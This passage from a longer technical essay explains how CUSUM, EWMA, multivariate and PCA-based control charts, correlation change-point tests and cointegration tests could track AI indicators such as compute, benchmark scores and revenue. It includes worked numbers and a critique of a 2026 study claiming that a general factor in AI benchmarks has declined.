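Comparing 8.4 readings with 44 overstates the advantage of the CUSUM with h = 4, because it also produces false alarms more than twice as often. A Shewhart chart with limits at 2.75 standard deviations would match its 168 readings between false alarms and detect the one-sigma shift in about 25 readings, so the CUSUM is still about three times as fast. With h = 5, the CUSUM produces fewer false alarms than the ordinary Shewhart chart and detects all but very large shifts faster. Engineers often run a Shewhart chart alongside it to catch the very large ones.

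More elaborate designs don't seem to help much. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) re-examines charts that add rules such as signaling after two successive readings beyond a limit. In its tests, a plain CUSUM with k just below 0.5 beat all the CUSUM designs with added rules, and a plain EWMA with λ = 0.1 beat the modified EWMA at every shift size.

For AI indicators, the detection delay in months matters more than the number of readings. The next table converts the run lengths for a one-sigma shift to months, with k = 0.5 for every CUSUM.

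| Chart | Monthly series: false alarm every | Monthly series: delay | Quarterly series: false alarm every | Quarterly series: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 2 | 1.6 years | 4.4 months | 4.8 years | 1.1 years |
| CUSUM, h = 3 | 4.9 years | 6.4 months | 15 years | 1.6 years |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 14 years | 8.4 months | 42 years | 2.1 years |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 39 years | 10.4 months | 116 years | 2.6 years |
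| Shewhart, limits at 3 | 31 years | 3.7 years | 93 years | 11 years |

The CUSUM greatly shortens the detection delay, but eight quarters is still two years, long enough for several generations of models to be released and replaced.

Individual run lengths also vary widely around these averages. SigmaXL, a software vendor, simulated a CUSUM that averaged 370 readings to a false alarm and found a median of 255. A monthly chart that averages one false alarm every 14 years still has up to about a 7% chance of producing one in its first year.

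These run lengths hold only if the analyst knows the true mean and standard deviation. A CUSUM is sensitive to an error in the estimated mean because it adds that error again at every reading. Sixteen calibration readings leave the mean uncertain by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With h = 4, the table from SAS implies that an error of that size would cause a false alarm every 74 readings on average, instead of every 168.

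Removing a trend makes false alarms more likely. With 15 quarters of calibration data, the standard error of the fitted slope is about 0.06 standard deviations a quarter. If the slope is wrong by one standard error, the residuals drift slowly away from zero, just as they would after a real change of pace. With no random scatter, this drift would trigger a false alarm after 13 quarters. An analyst who sees a CUSUM climb gently for three years should first suspect an error in the fitted trend.

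When monitoring begins in the middle of a suspected change, the analyst can detect it faster by starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero. For h = 5, this head start cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average run length between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430. The head start helps only if the shift is already present when monitoring begins, because otherwise the sum soon falls back to zero.

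### What ten charts cost

Anyone tracking AI will want more than one indicator, but each added chart makes false alarms more frequent. If ten independent monthly charts each average 168 months between false alarms, the panel will produce one about every 17 months (168/10). If the charts are quarterly and each averages 168 quarters, the panel will produce one every four years or slightly longer.

To bring the run length for the whole panel back to 168, each chart needs a run length of about 1,680, which requires an h of about 6.3. The delay for a one-sigma shift then rises from 8.4 readings to about 13, or more than three years of quarterly data.

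Real AI indicators are not independent. When they are positively correlated, their false alarms tend to coincide, so alarms are more than 17 months apart on average. But when two or three charts raise an alarm in the same month, they seem to confirm each other, even though they may all reflect the same chance fluctuation.

### Setting the limit by what errors cost

Raising h by one multiplies the run length between false alarms by almost three and adds about two readings to the delay. Where to stop depends on what each error costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, D the cost of one reading's delay, and T the average number of readings between real changes. The expected cost from one change to the next is roughly

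F × T / (run length to a false alarm) + D × (run length to a true alarm)

Suppose a monthly series has a real shift of one standard deviation every five years on average, so T = 60. The figures below are delays in months and use the run lengths from SAS for k = 0.5.

| Cost of a false alarm | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 | h = 5 | h = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month of delay | 7.6 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 12.4 |
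| 5 months of delay | 20.0 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| 20 months of delay | 66.7 | 26.8 | 15.5 | 13.0 | 13.3 |

An analyst who responds to an alarm with an afternoon of checking the data should use a limit of about 3 or less. A company that would halt a project, or a forecaster who would publicly announce that a trend had broken, has more to lose from a false alarm and should use a limit of 4 or 5. The same person can use a low limit for private checks and a higher one for public claims.

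For quarterly series, the best limit is lower. With the same five-year interval and each false alarm counted as five months of delay, h = 2 is better than h = 3. But h = 2 gives a false alarm about every 4.8 years, so roughly half of alarms would be false. Quarterly data therefore cannot give alarms that are both prompt and trustworthy for a shift of this size.

The formula is only a guide, because it assumes the sum is at zero whenever a change occurs. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) shows that a more formal and widely used cost formula, which Lorenzen and Vance proposed in 1986, is incorrect for EWMA charts and other charts with memory.

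### Running sums and averages for several indicators

Separate CUSUMs have the same blind spot as separate Shewhart charts, since they ignore the correlations. Crosier's multivariate CUSUM (MCUSUM) accumulates the deviations of all the indicators as a vector. As Fricker (2007), in *Directionally Sensitive Multivariate Statistical Process Control Procedures with Application to Syndromic Surveillance*, describes it, the analyst repeats four steps at each reading:

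1. Add the new deviations from the mean, x(t) − μ, to the stored vector S(t−1).
2. Calculate the Mahalanobis length C of the result, which is the square root of vᵀΣ⁻¹v for a vector v.
3. If C is no more than k, reset the vector to zero. Otherwise multiply it by (1 − k/C), which shortens it by k.
4. Raise an alarm if the length of the shortened vector exceeds h.

If one of the two standardised indicators from the earlier example, which have a correlation of 0.8, stays 0.32 standard deviations above its mean and the other stays 0.32 below, separate CUSUMs with k = 0.5 would remain at zero. But the pair has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, so the MCUSUM vector grows in length by 0.5 at each reading. With a limit of 5.485, which gives an average of 200 readings between false alarms for two variables, the alarm comes at the eleventh reading. If both indicators were 0.32 above their means, the distance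 would be only a third, and the MCUSUM would also stay at zero.

The multivariate EWMA (MEWMA) of Lowry and colleagues (1992) smooths first and measures the distance afterwards:

1. Update the vector of averages, Z(t) = λ(x(t) − μ) + (1 − λ)Z(t−1), starting from zero.
2. Multiply the covariance matrix Σ by λ/(2 − λ) to get the long-run covariance of Z.
3. Calculate T² = ZᵀΣ_Z⁻¹Z, where Σ_Z is that covariance.
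4. Raise an alarm if T² exceeds the control limit.

*The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (Knoth, 2018) gives limits of 8.63 for two indicators, 10.78 for three, 12.72 for four and 22.66 for ten, for λ = 0.1 and an average of 200 readings between false alarms. In the two-indicator example, the MEWMA also raises an alarm at the eleventh reading. An ordinary T-squared chart with the same average interval between false alarms would take about 42 readings on average to detect a shift of this size. In *Multivariate Control Charts*, a MEWMA of four simulated variables detects a shift with a Mahalanobis distance of about 1 after seven readings.

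These delays depend on the value of the average, Z, when the change begins. Knoth warns that the usual assumption that Z starts at zero can be substantially misleading. In the two-indicator example, detection takes 15 readings instead of 11 if Z starts on the opposite side of the mean from the change, with a T² of 4.

Smoothing also hides brief events. *Common Multivariate Control Charts* (trgrimm) presents a simulation with five isolated outliers among 200 readings of three variables. The T-squared chart flags all five immediately. The MEWMA chart misses some of them, and catches one only because another outlier came three readings earlier. Missing isolated outliers may be welcome for AI indicators, since a single strange quarter is often a reporting quirk. An analyst who also wants to detect sudden breaks can run both charts, but this produces more false alarms.

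The advantage of joint charts over separate ones depends on the correlations between indicators. If the two indicators were uncorrelated, only one moved by one standard deviation, and the readings had no scatter, separate CUSUMs would raise an alarm at the tenth reading and an MCUSUM with the same overall false-alarm rate at the eleventh. Joint charts also need a covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from a short history, and their alarms do not identify which indicator moved.

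Fricker compared the approaches for disease surveillance, where health departments run many separate charts and care only about increases, so his version of the MCUSUM sets any negative component of the vector to zero. In simulations with six variables he preferred it to separate CUSUMs, but on real surveillance data the two performed similarly. The real data were autocorrelated, as AI series are, so the advantage seen in simulations may not hold for AI indicators either.

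If the analyst knows in advance which gap matters, a plain CUSUM of that gap is simpler and raises an alarm sooner. In the example, it does so at the ninth reading instead of the eleventh, with the same false-alarm rate. But this gain can easily be lost if the analyst guesses the shift wrong. Fricker cites a test by Healy, designed for a shift to one exact set of means, that outperforms Crosier's method when the guess is right but does worse even for some shifts close to the guess.

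### Autocorrelated residuals

Autocorrelation affects charts with memory more than it affects T-squared charts. Vanhatalo and Kulahci found that a T-squared chart kept roughly its intended false-alarm rate when they estimated the ordinary covariance from a long history. That estimate does not protect a CUSUM, because the variance of its sum also depends on the correlation between successive readings. If half of each reading's deviation from the mean carries over to the next, the variance of a long sum is 1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 3 times as large as it would be for independent readings with the same variance. Ordinary runs of high values then look like shifts in the mean.

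Wu (2006), in *The Performance of Multivariate Quality-Control Charts for Autocorrelated Bivariate Data*, measured the effect of autocorrelation on charts of two variables, using control limits that give about 200 readings between false alarms when the data are independent.

| Share of the previous value that carries over | MEWMA, λ = 0.1 | MCUSUM, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 201 | 200 |
| 0.5 in both variables | 26 | 22 |
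| 0.9 in one, 0.1 in the other | 21 | 14 |
| −0.5 in both variables | 1,816 | 4,601 |

For a monthly series, the second row means a false alarm about every two years instead of every 17. trgrimm describes the MEWMA as fairly robust to dependence between readings, but Wu's figures contradict this when the dependence is as strong as it could easily be in AI series.

Raising the limits restores the false-alarm rate but makes detection much slower. Wu tested both charts on data in which half of each value carried over to the next, after resetting the limits to give about 200 readings between false alarms again. The MEWMA took 115 readings to detect her smallest shift, compared with 29 for an equally distant shift in independent data. The MCUSUM took 81, compared with 34. Whether the residuals are autocorrelated matters more than which of the two charts is used.

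The alternative is a residual chart, although its chance of catching a lasting shift drops after the first shifted reading, as *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) also notes. A CUSUM of the residuals can still accumulate the smaller shift that remains. When half of each value carries over to the next, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the series moves the average residual by 1.15 residual standard deviations at first and 0.58 from then on. By the run lengths in the first table, a CUSUM with h = 4 would need roughly 20 readings to detect the shift, compared with 8.4 for independent data. In a quarterly series, that is about five years instead of two.

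## Testing whether the correlations themselves have changed

The joint charts described so far compare each new reading with a covariance matrix that the analyst estimated once, in the calibration period. An alarm can therefore mean that an indicator has moved away from its usual level, or that the levels are unchanged but the indicators no longer move together as they did.

In the earlier example, the two standardised indicators have a correlation of 0.8 and the 1% limit for T-squared is 9.21. If the means stay the same and the correlation falls to 0.5, T-squared crosses the limit about once every 14 readings instead of once every 100. If the correlation falls to zero, it does so about once every five. A weaker correlation can therefore trigger alarms just as a shifted mean can. If the correlation rises to 0.95, alarms become rarer, about one in 240 readings, because the readings lie closer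 to the long axis of the original ellipse.

### Principal components and the squared prediction error

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the indicators with the same number of uncorrelated weighted combinations, called components. The first component has the largest variance possible, and each later one has the largest variance possible while remaining uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Each component's variance is an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. For standardised indicators, the eigenvalues add up to the number of indicators.

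Suppose compute, capability and revenue, measured as standardised deviations from trend, have a correlation of 0.8 in every pair. The first component weights all three equally and has an eigenvalue of 2.6, or 87% of the total of 3. The other two have eigenvalues of 0.2 each. An analyst who keeps only the first component calculates two statistics for each new reading:

1. T-squared within the retained component, which is the component's squared value divided by its eigenvalue.
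2. The squared prediction error (SPE, also called Q), which is the sum of the squared gaps between the actual values and the values that the retained component predicts.

With equal weights, the predicted value for each indicator is the average of the three. At (1.5, 1.5, −1.5) the average is 0.5, so the gaps are 1, 1 and −2, and the SPE is 6.

| Compute, capability, revenue | T-squared (1% limit 6.63) | SPE (1% limit 1.84) |
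|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 10.4 | 0 |
| 1.5, 1.5, −1.5 | 0.3 | 6.0 |

A large common movement raises T-squared and leaves the SPE at zero, while a divergence raises the SPE and barely changes T-squared. Revenue accounts for 4 of the 6 points of SPE in the last row, so it is the obvious place to look, but a joint rise in compute and capability would produce the same gaps.

The SPE limit uses an approximation by the statistician George Box, which *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (Yu and Sun, 2012) recommends. The eigenvalues of the discarded components sum to 0.4 here, and their squares sum to 0.08. The limit is 0.08/0.4 = 0.2 times the 1% value of a chi-squared distribution with 0.4²/0.08 = 2 degrees of freedom. That value is 9.21, so the limit is about 1.84.

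Running two charts doubles the opportunities for a false alarm. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) handles this by giving each chart half the intended false-alarm rate, which in the example raises the limits to 7.88 and 2.12. Yu and Sun instead divide each statistic by its limit and add the results, which gives a single chart but doesn't show which kind of change occurred.

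The split doesn't make detection faster. If all three correlations fall from 0.8 to 0.5, the SPE chart with the stricter limit raises an alarm about once every eight readings, as does an ordinary T-squared chart of all three indicators. But the split does help the analyst diagnose the change, because T-squared within the first component raises fewer alarms after the correlations fall.

The SPE also helps when the history is short. It sums unweighted squares, so it avoids the division by near-zero variances that inflates ordinary T-squared for wide panels. However, the larger errors of looser relations can mask a small but real break in the tightest one.

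JMP's *Multivariate Control Chart* shows the difference on simulated measurements from a printing process. Three components explain over 94% of the variation in 13 variables, and the control limits come from 50 ordinary observations. The correlations change at observation 51 and the means at observation 81. The T-squared chart misses the change in correlations and detects the change in means at observation 85, while a scaled version of the SPE detects the change in correlations immediately. This is a single run with a change that JMP chose, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it works.

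Chemical engineers still run the two statistics together. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for operating chemical plants with AI agents, applies them to 42 features and confirms a fault only after three consecutive samples exceed a limit. That rule filters out isolated outliers and causes little delay when samples arrive quickly. With quarterly AI data, it would delay every detection by at least six months.

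One high SPE reading is weak evidence that a correlation has changed, because a one-off shock to revenue would produce it too. The gaps between actual revenue and the model's predictions over later quarters help to separate the possibilities. If revenue has settled at a lower level relative to compute and capability, the gap will stay negative. If the three have become more loosely connected, large gaps will appear in both directions. But three gaps in a row will share a sign 25% of the time by chance, so the analyst needs more than three quarters of data to tell.

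### How much data a correlation test needs

The direct approach is to estimate the correlation before and after a suspected change and compare the two. An analyst can calculate how much data this requires using Fisher's transformation, a standard formula that makes the sampling error of a correlation roughly normal. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 at the 5% level requires about 38 independent readings on each side of the change, or nine and a half years of quarterly data on each side. Detecting a fall from 0.8 to zero still requires about 16 readings on each side.

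These figures assume a known date for the suspected change. *Testing and Estimating Change-Points in the Covariance Matrix* (2019) drops that assumption by using a running sum of products of the readings. For two indicators, the analyst multiplies their deviations from the mean at each date, adds up the products, and compares the running total with a straight line from zero to the final total. The total fluctuates around the line if the covariance is constant but bends away if it changes, and the date when the total is farthest from the line is a natural estimate of when the change occurred.

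*Projection inference for high-dimensional covariance matrices with structured shrinkage targets* (2022) presents a later version of the test that keeps its intended false-alarm rate in large samples even when other properties of the series change. But large samples are not available for AI indicators, and searching for the date of a change requires more data than testing one date chosen in advance.

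### Eigenvalue shares and the absorption ratio

With many indicators, it is convenient to summarise all the correlations by the share of variance in the first component. If every pair of p indicators has the same correlation r, the share is

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

The first principal component's share of the variance is 92.5% for four indicators with a correlation of 0.9, and 57% for four with a correlation of 0.43. This share is essentially the average correlation on another scale. A fall means the indicators have become more independent, but it doesn't identify which of them have separated.

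Finance has used this idea for over a decade. *Principal Components as a Measure of Systemic Risk* (Kritzman, Li and colleagues, 2011) introduced the absorption ratio, the share of the variance in asset returns that a fixed number of principal components explains. It measures how tightly markets are connected, whereas the turbulence index measures how unusual one period's returns are. When the absorption ratio is high, a shock to one asset will probably spread to others, and Kritzman and colleagues proposed a high ratio as an early warning of market stress.

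In *Application of the Absorption Ratio to Illustrate Financial Connectedness and Interlinkages*, Apps (2020) later calculated the ratio for ten European banks and insurers from 900 daily returns between December 2005 and June 2009. She used a rolling window of 365 days and measured each shift as the two-week average minus the one-year average, divided by the one-year standard deviation. A single component explained 70% to 80% of the variation at times, particularly when the crisis was most severe, but the ratio did not appear to give advance warning. Ten stocks from one sector are a narrower sample than the market-wide one Kritzman and colleagues used, so this result does not clearly refute theirs. It suggests that a component's share may describe a disruption better than it predicts one, even with daily data.

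Apps worked with returns, which were stationary in her tests. AI indicators mostly trend, and PCA on trending series can find common factors that do not exist. Onatski and Wang's *Spurious Factor Analysis* (2021) shows that a few components absorb nearly all the variation in large panels of unrelated series with unit roots, and that standard criteria for choosing the number of factors select these components. In a large panel of long, independent random walks with equal shocks, the first component explains about 61% (6/π²) of the variation. Their *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (2024) extends the result to series that only nearly have a unit root.

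Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, propose forecasting each series from its own past and applying PCA to the forecast errors, which are stationary for a broad range of trends. They find that two-year-ahead errors work well with 50 years of data and that one-period-ahead errors work in much shorter samples. With 15 quarters of an AI indicator, forecasting each quarter from the previous four would leave 11 errors, and the regression would have to estimate its five coefficients from those same 11 quarters.

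### Krakauer's study of AI benchmarks

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) of the Santa Fe Institute looks for a change in the correlation structure of AI data. The paper analyzes AI models' scores the way psychologists analyze people's scores on a set of tests. In human scores, the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance, and psychologists call it general intelligence, or g. Krakauer asks how large the equivalent component is for AI models and whether it has shrunk.

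He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the model-benchmark combinations have a score, so the main analyses use much less data. Twenty-two models have scores on all four of MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (coding). Nineteen of those also have a score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

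Krakauer divides the 22 models into four periods by the dominant approach to building them. The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models. He also shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, so that any remaining correlation between benchmarks is due to chance. The last column gives the 95th percentile of the first component's share across these shuffles.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share | Share exceeded in 5% of shuffles |
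|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | No test |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | No test |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as the general factor splintering. In his account, developers at first all trained larger models in the same way, so every ability rose together. Later, reasoning models outperformed others on hard mathematics and science without a matching gain in recall.

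The 64% comes from four models, and with so few, unrelated benchmarks can look correlated by chance. With seven models, shuffled scores reach 64% one time in twenty, and with four they must reach it more often. For four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the squared shares of the components should add up to 0.50 on average. The observed shares in the last period, about 64% and 35%, give 0.53, so we can learn little from that period. Krakauer acknowledges that four models cannot confirm a second factor, and in the samples large enough for his shuffling test, no second component passes.

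The small sample also makes the fall in correlation uncertain. For any one pair of benchmarks, a drop from 0.90 among eight models to 0.43 among four is only about 0.9 standard errors by Fisher's transformation. Using all six pairs reduces the standard error, but by less than six independent pairs would, because all six are measured on the same models.

Correlations can also fall just because the models become more alike. Suppose general capability accounts for 90% of the variance in each score, so that any two scores have a correlation of 0.9. If the next group of models is half as spread out in general capability and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to 0.69 and the first component's share falls to 77%. This drop is slightly larger than the decline between the second and third periods.

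This explanation is plausible because the period with the 92% share lasts 13 months and the next only six. MATH scores rose by about 34 points a year across the sample, so a longer period mixes weaker and stronger models. Krakauer argues that improvement over time cannot explain the decline because there is almost no trend within six months, but the high starting value comes from the longer period. Benchmarks near their ceiling have a similar effect, since strong models then differ by little more than noise.

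### The change-point test and what remains of the finding

Krakauer also looks for the date when the correlations changed. He adds the models one at a time in order of release, recalculates the first component's share at each step, and applies a CUSUM to the resulting sequence. The largest deviation falls in early 2024, with a p-value of 0.004 from 10,000 random reorderings.

That p-value is not reliable, because successive windows have all but one model in common. The share for 16 models must be close to the share for the first 15 of them, so the sequence moves slowly even when nothing has changed. Random reordering removes this smoothness, so almost any slowly moving sequence looks exceptional by comparison. Krakauer notes the overlap and warns that the test does not distinguish a trend over time from a structural change.

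The change behind the p-value is also small. The first component's share stays above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. Krakauer attributes the difference from the period-by-period results to each window keeping all the old models, which would dilute a late decline. A rolling window that dropped old models would avoid this but would contain very few models.

A second CUSUM, on the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second, gives a p-value below 0.001. The ratio jumped from about 12 to about 28 when GPT-4-era models entered, peaked at 31 and ended at 24. Since it ended at about twice its early level, the detected break is probably a strengthening of the general factor. The break also predates the reasoning models that are supposed to have caused the splintering.

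Krakauer places more emphasis on a change in the direction of the first component, which is the set of weights it gives the benchmarks. On five benchmarks, the direction turns by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 enters, compared with one to three degrees for most other steps. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turns it back by 5.6 degrees. One unusual model can therefore explain the rotation, and the change would last only if later models shifted the weights in the same direction.

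The remaining evidence for specialisation comes from subtracting the first component and correlating the residuals. On five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations become negative, with a mean of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this effect, which Krakauer takes as a sign that models trade one ability against another. When a component weights five benchmarks almost equally, each model's residuals add up to nearly zero, which forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The individual correlations could still be informative, since MATH and GPQA Diamond stay positively correlated at 0.59 while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond reach −0.80.

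Detrending is the most useful check in the study. Krakauer fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and repeats the PCA on the residuals. The first component's share of the variance falls from 90% to 77% on five benchmarks and from 93% to 81% on four, so some of the correlation between benchmarks came from all scores rising over time. But every pair of benchmarks remains positively correlated after detrending, so a model that scores above the trend on one tends to do so on the others. The detrended analysis establishes this common factor, but it pools all the periods and so cannot show whether the factor weakened.

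The common factor also appears in larger samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a single factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and Krakauer cites an earlier analysis of 591 models in which the share was 66%. Not every study finds just one factor. An early study of 29 models, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews, found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Still, the 64% share among four models looks less like a collapse when compared with 66% among 591, although the two figures come from different sets of benchmarks. The general factor is well supported, but its decline since early 2024 remains a hypothesis.

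Even a confirmed decline in the correlations between benchmarks would not show whether capability had diverged from cost or adoption, though it would matter for the ECI, which compresses benchmarks into one score. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) comes closer to that question, but it also relies on benchmark scores. It uses 421 model configurations to test whether benchmarks of economic work fit the same general factor, and finds that structural and predictive tests disagree. Each model adds a row to a benchmark dataset, so a busy quarter can add dozens, whereas a panel of capability, cost and adoption gains one row a quarter however many models come out.

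## Cointegration tests for a stable long-run relation

The charts and correlation tests so far mostly work on deviations from a trend or a mean. But the question of whether capability has diverged from compute is usually about the levels of the two series. If the series drift, a good fit from regressing one on the other is almost no evidence of a stable relation between them.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, showed how often regression finds a relation between unrelated random walks. They simulated 100 pairs with 50 observations each. A test at the 5% level should find a relation in about five pairs, but it found one in 76 of them. They calculated that a t-statistic would have to reach 11.2, instead of the usual 2 or so, to be significant. When they regressed one random walk on five unrelated ones, the share of false findings rose to 96%.

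The ordinary test fails because it assumes that the residuals are independent. The gap between two unrelated random walks is also a random walk, so the residuals stay on one side of the fitted line for long stretches, and the test counts each stretch as many independent observations that agree. This can happen even without an exact unit root. For two unrelated stationary series of 20 observations, in which 90% of each value carries over to the next, one series on average "explains" 47% of the variance of the other.

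Regressing period-to-period changes on each other, instead of levels, removes most of the problem. In the same simulations, these regressions gave false findings between 2% and 10% of the time. Granger and Newbold also cite a regression of British consumption on autonomous expenditure and the money stock from 1947 to 1962. It has 16 annual observations, about as many as the quarterly AI series have. The adjusted R² was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes.

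An analyst who tracks only changes can also miss a lasting gap. If capability falls a year behind its usual relation to compute and stays there, the changes look odd for one quarter and then return to normal. Only the levels show that the gap never closed.

### Gaps that close

Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, showed when levels are safe to use. For two cointegrated series y and x, the stationary combination is the gap z = y − βx, which repeatedly crosses its mean. In American data, they found that consumption and income were cointegrated, as were short and long interest rates. Wages and prices were not, although one would expect a link between them.

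They also proved that cointegrated series must follow an error correction model, in which the last period's gap helps to predict the next changes:

Δy(t) = −a z(t−1) + shock

Δx(t) = b z(t−1) + shock

Here Δ means the change since the previous period. Suppose β = 1, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, and y is 5 units too high relative to x. In the next quarter y falls by 1.5 and x rises by 0.5, which leaves a gap of 3. A quarter later the gap is 1.8. At least one of a and b must differ from zero, because otherwise neither series would adjust to close the gap.

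Which adjustment coefficients differ from zero matters for interpretation, because the gap looks the same whichever variable adjusts. If capability runs ahead of compute, the gap could close because progress slows until compute catches up, or because better models bring in revenue that companies spend on chips.

### The Engle-Granger test with numbers

The procedure has three steps:

1. Test each series for a unit root by regressing its change on its previous level. This is the Dickey-Fuller test. A coefficient of zero means a unit root, and a clearly negative one means that the series tends to return to its mean.
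2. Regress one series on the other to estimate β, and keep the residuals.
3. Regress the change in the residual on its previous value. A clearly negative coefficient, the adjustment coefficient, means that gaps close.

If the errors in the last step are correlated over time, the analyst adds earlier changes in the residual to the regression, which makes the test "augmented".

Step 2 is the regression that Granger and Newbold warned about, but Engle and Granger use it only to estimate β and ignore its standard errors. If the series are cointegrated, every combination except the right one drifts over time, so least squares finds the right one quickly. If they are not cointegrated, step 3 is supposed to detect that.

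Suppose that an analyst has 26 quarters of two indicators, which give 25 changes, and step 3 yields an adjustment coefficient of −0.40 with a standard error of 0.12. The t-statistic is −3.33. Is that enough? The ordinary tables for t-statistics do not apply, so MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, simulated the right ones and summarised them in formulas. For a single series, the 5% value with T observations is

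−2.862 − 2.890/T − 4.23/T² − 40.0/T³

which is −2.99 for T = 25. For the residual of a regression between two series it is

−3.336 − 6.110/T − 6.82/T²

or −3.59. The statistic of −3.33 passes the Dickey-Fuller value and fails the cointegration value. It does pass the 10% cointegration value of −3.22, so this is weak evidence for a relation.

The second value is stricter because step 2 uses least squares, which chooses the β that makes the residuals as small as possible. As a result, even unrelated series give residuals that look more stationary than they are. Adding series strengthens this effect because least squares has more coefficients to fit. The table shows 5% critical values calculated from MacKinnon's formulas.

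| Series in the relation | T = 25, no trend | T = 25, with trend | T = 50, no trend | T = 50, with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or weights known in advance | −2.99 | −3.60 | −2.92 | −3.50 |
| 2 | −3.59 | −4.18 | −3.46 | −3.98 |
| 3 | −4.10 | −4.62 | −3.92 | −4.36 |
| 5 | −5.00 | −5.44 | −4.70 | −5.07 |

For AI indicators, the columns with a trend are usually the relevant ones. The limits in the columns without a trend assume random walks that do not grow on average, and MacKinnon warns that they can be quite misleading when the series do grow. Adding a time trend to the regression in step 2 solves this but makes the limit stricter. With a standard error of 0.12, the adjustment coefficient would then have to be about −0.50 or lower to pass.

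The result also depends on which series the analyst puts on the left-hand side in step 2. MacKinnon suggests repeating the test with the series swapped, especially when the statistic is close to the limit.

Knowing the weights in advance makes the test much easier to pass. In the earlier relation between compute, spending and chip performance per dollar, all the weights are one in logarithms. An analyst who trusts these weights can calculate the gap directly and use the first row of the table instead of the third. With 25 observations and no trend, the critical value is then −2.99 instead of −4.10. But if the weights are wrong, for example because the cost figures include salaries, the gap will drift and the test may never find a relation, however long the series is.

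### Johansen's rank test

Engle and Granger's procedure finds at most one relation. With compute, spending, chip performance per dollar and the ECI in one panel there could be two, one that ties compute to the money and one that ties the ECI to compute. The econometrician Søren Johansen's method, which Ericsson and MacKinnon (2002), in *Distributions of error correction tests for cointegration*, set beside the alternatives, treats all the series symmetrically and counts the relations. It fits an error correction model to the whole panel:

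Δx(t) = Πx(t−1) + earlier changes + constant + shock

Here x is the list of p series and Π is a p-by-p matrix of coefficients on their previous levels. The rank of Π, the number of independent rows, is the number of cointegrating relations. If the rank is zero, there are no such relations and past levels do not help predict future changes. If the rank is p, every series is stationary on its own.

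To find the rank, the analyst calculates p numbers between 0 and 1, λ₁ to λₚ in descending order, which measure how strongly combinations of past levels predict combinations of changes. The trace statistic for the hypothesis of at most r relations is

−T × [ln(1 − λᵣ₊₁) + … + ln(1 − λₚ)]

Suppose two series have 25 observations each, with λ₁ = 0.45 and λ₂ = 0.08. For r = 0 the statistic is 17.0, above the 5% critical value of 15.5 for long samples, so the analyst rejects the hypothesis of no cointegrating relation. For r = 1 the statistic is 2.1, below the critical value of 3.8, so the analyst concludes that there is one cointegrating relation.

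That conclusion is unsafe in a sample this short, because the model estimates many coefficients from few observations, which makes the λs too large. A common correction multiplies the statistic by (T − pk)/T, where k is the number of past periods in the model. With k = 2, this factor is 21/25, which reduces the statistic from 17.0 to 14.3, and the test no longer detects a relation.

If the correction is about right, it also indicates roughly how often the uncorrected test finds relations that don't exist. The next table uses a standard approximation to the distribution of the trace statistic, with k = 2 and a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

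| Series in the panel | False positives, T = 25 | False positives, T = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 7% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% |
| 5 | About 90% | 39% |

These figures are rough, particularly the one for five series and 25 observations, where each equation has 11 coefficients. Still, an uncorrected Johansen test on a wide panel of AI indicators would nearly always indicate cointegration, so that result would be almost no evidence of it.

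### How often the tests find a real relation

Engle and Granger tried seven versions of their test on simulated series of 100 observations. When 10% of the gap closed each period, the best version for that set-up detected the relation 20% of the time, compared with 66% when 20% of the gap closed.

These results depend roughly on the number of observations multiplied by the share of the gap that closes each period, so they can be rescaled for shorter samples. This table lists the share that must close each period.

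| Observations | For about a 20% chance of detection | For about a 66% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 20% |
| 50 | 20% | 40% |
| 25 | 40% | 80% |

With 25 quarters, then, the test would miss a relation that closes 40% of any gap per quarter about four times in five. The earlier example adjusted at this speed and came close to passing, but its standard error happened to be small. At that speed and sample length, the standard error is usually nearer 0.16, which would have given a t-statistic of −2.5. Including a time trend makes detection a little less likely. With 15 quarters, about two-thirds of the gap would have to close each quarter for even a 20% chance of detection. MacKinnon's latest simulations also start at 20 observations, so his formulas may not give a reliable limit for a sample that short.

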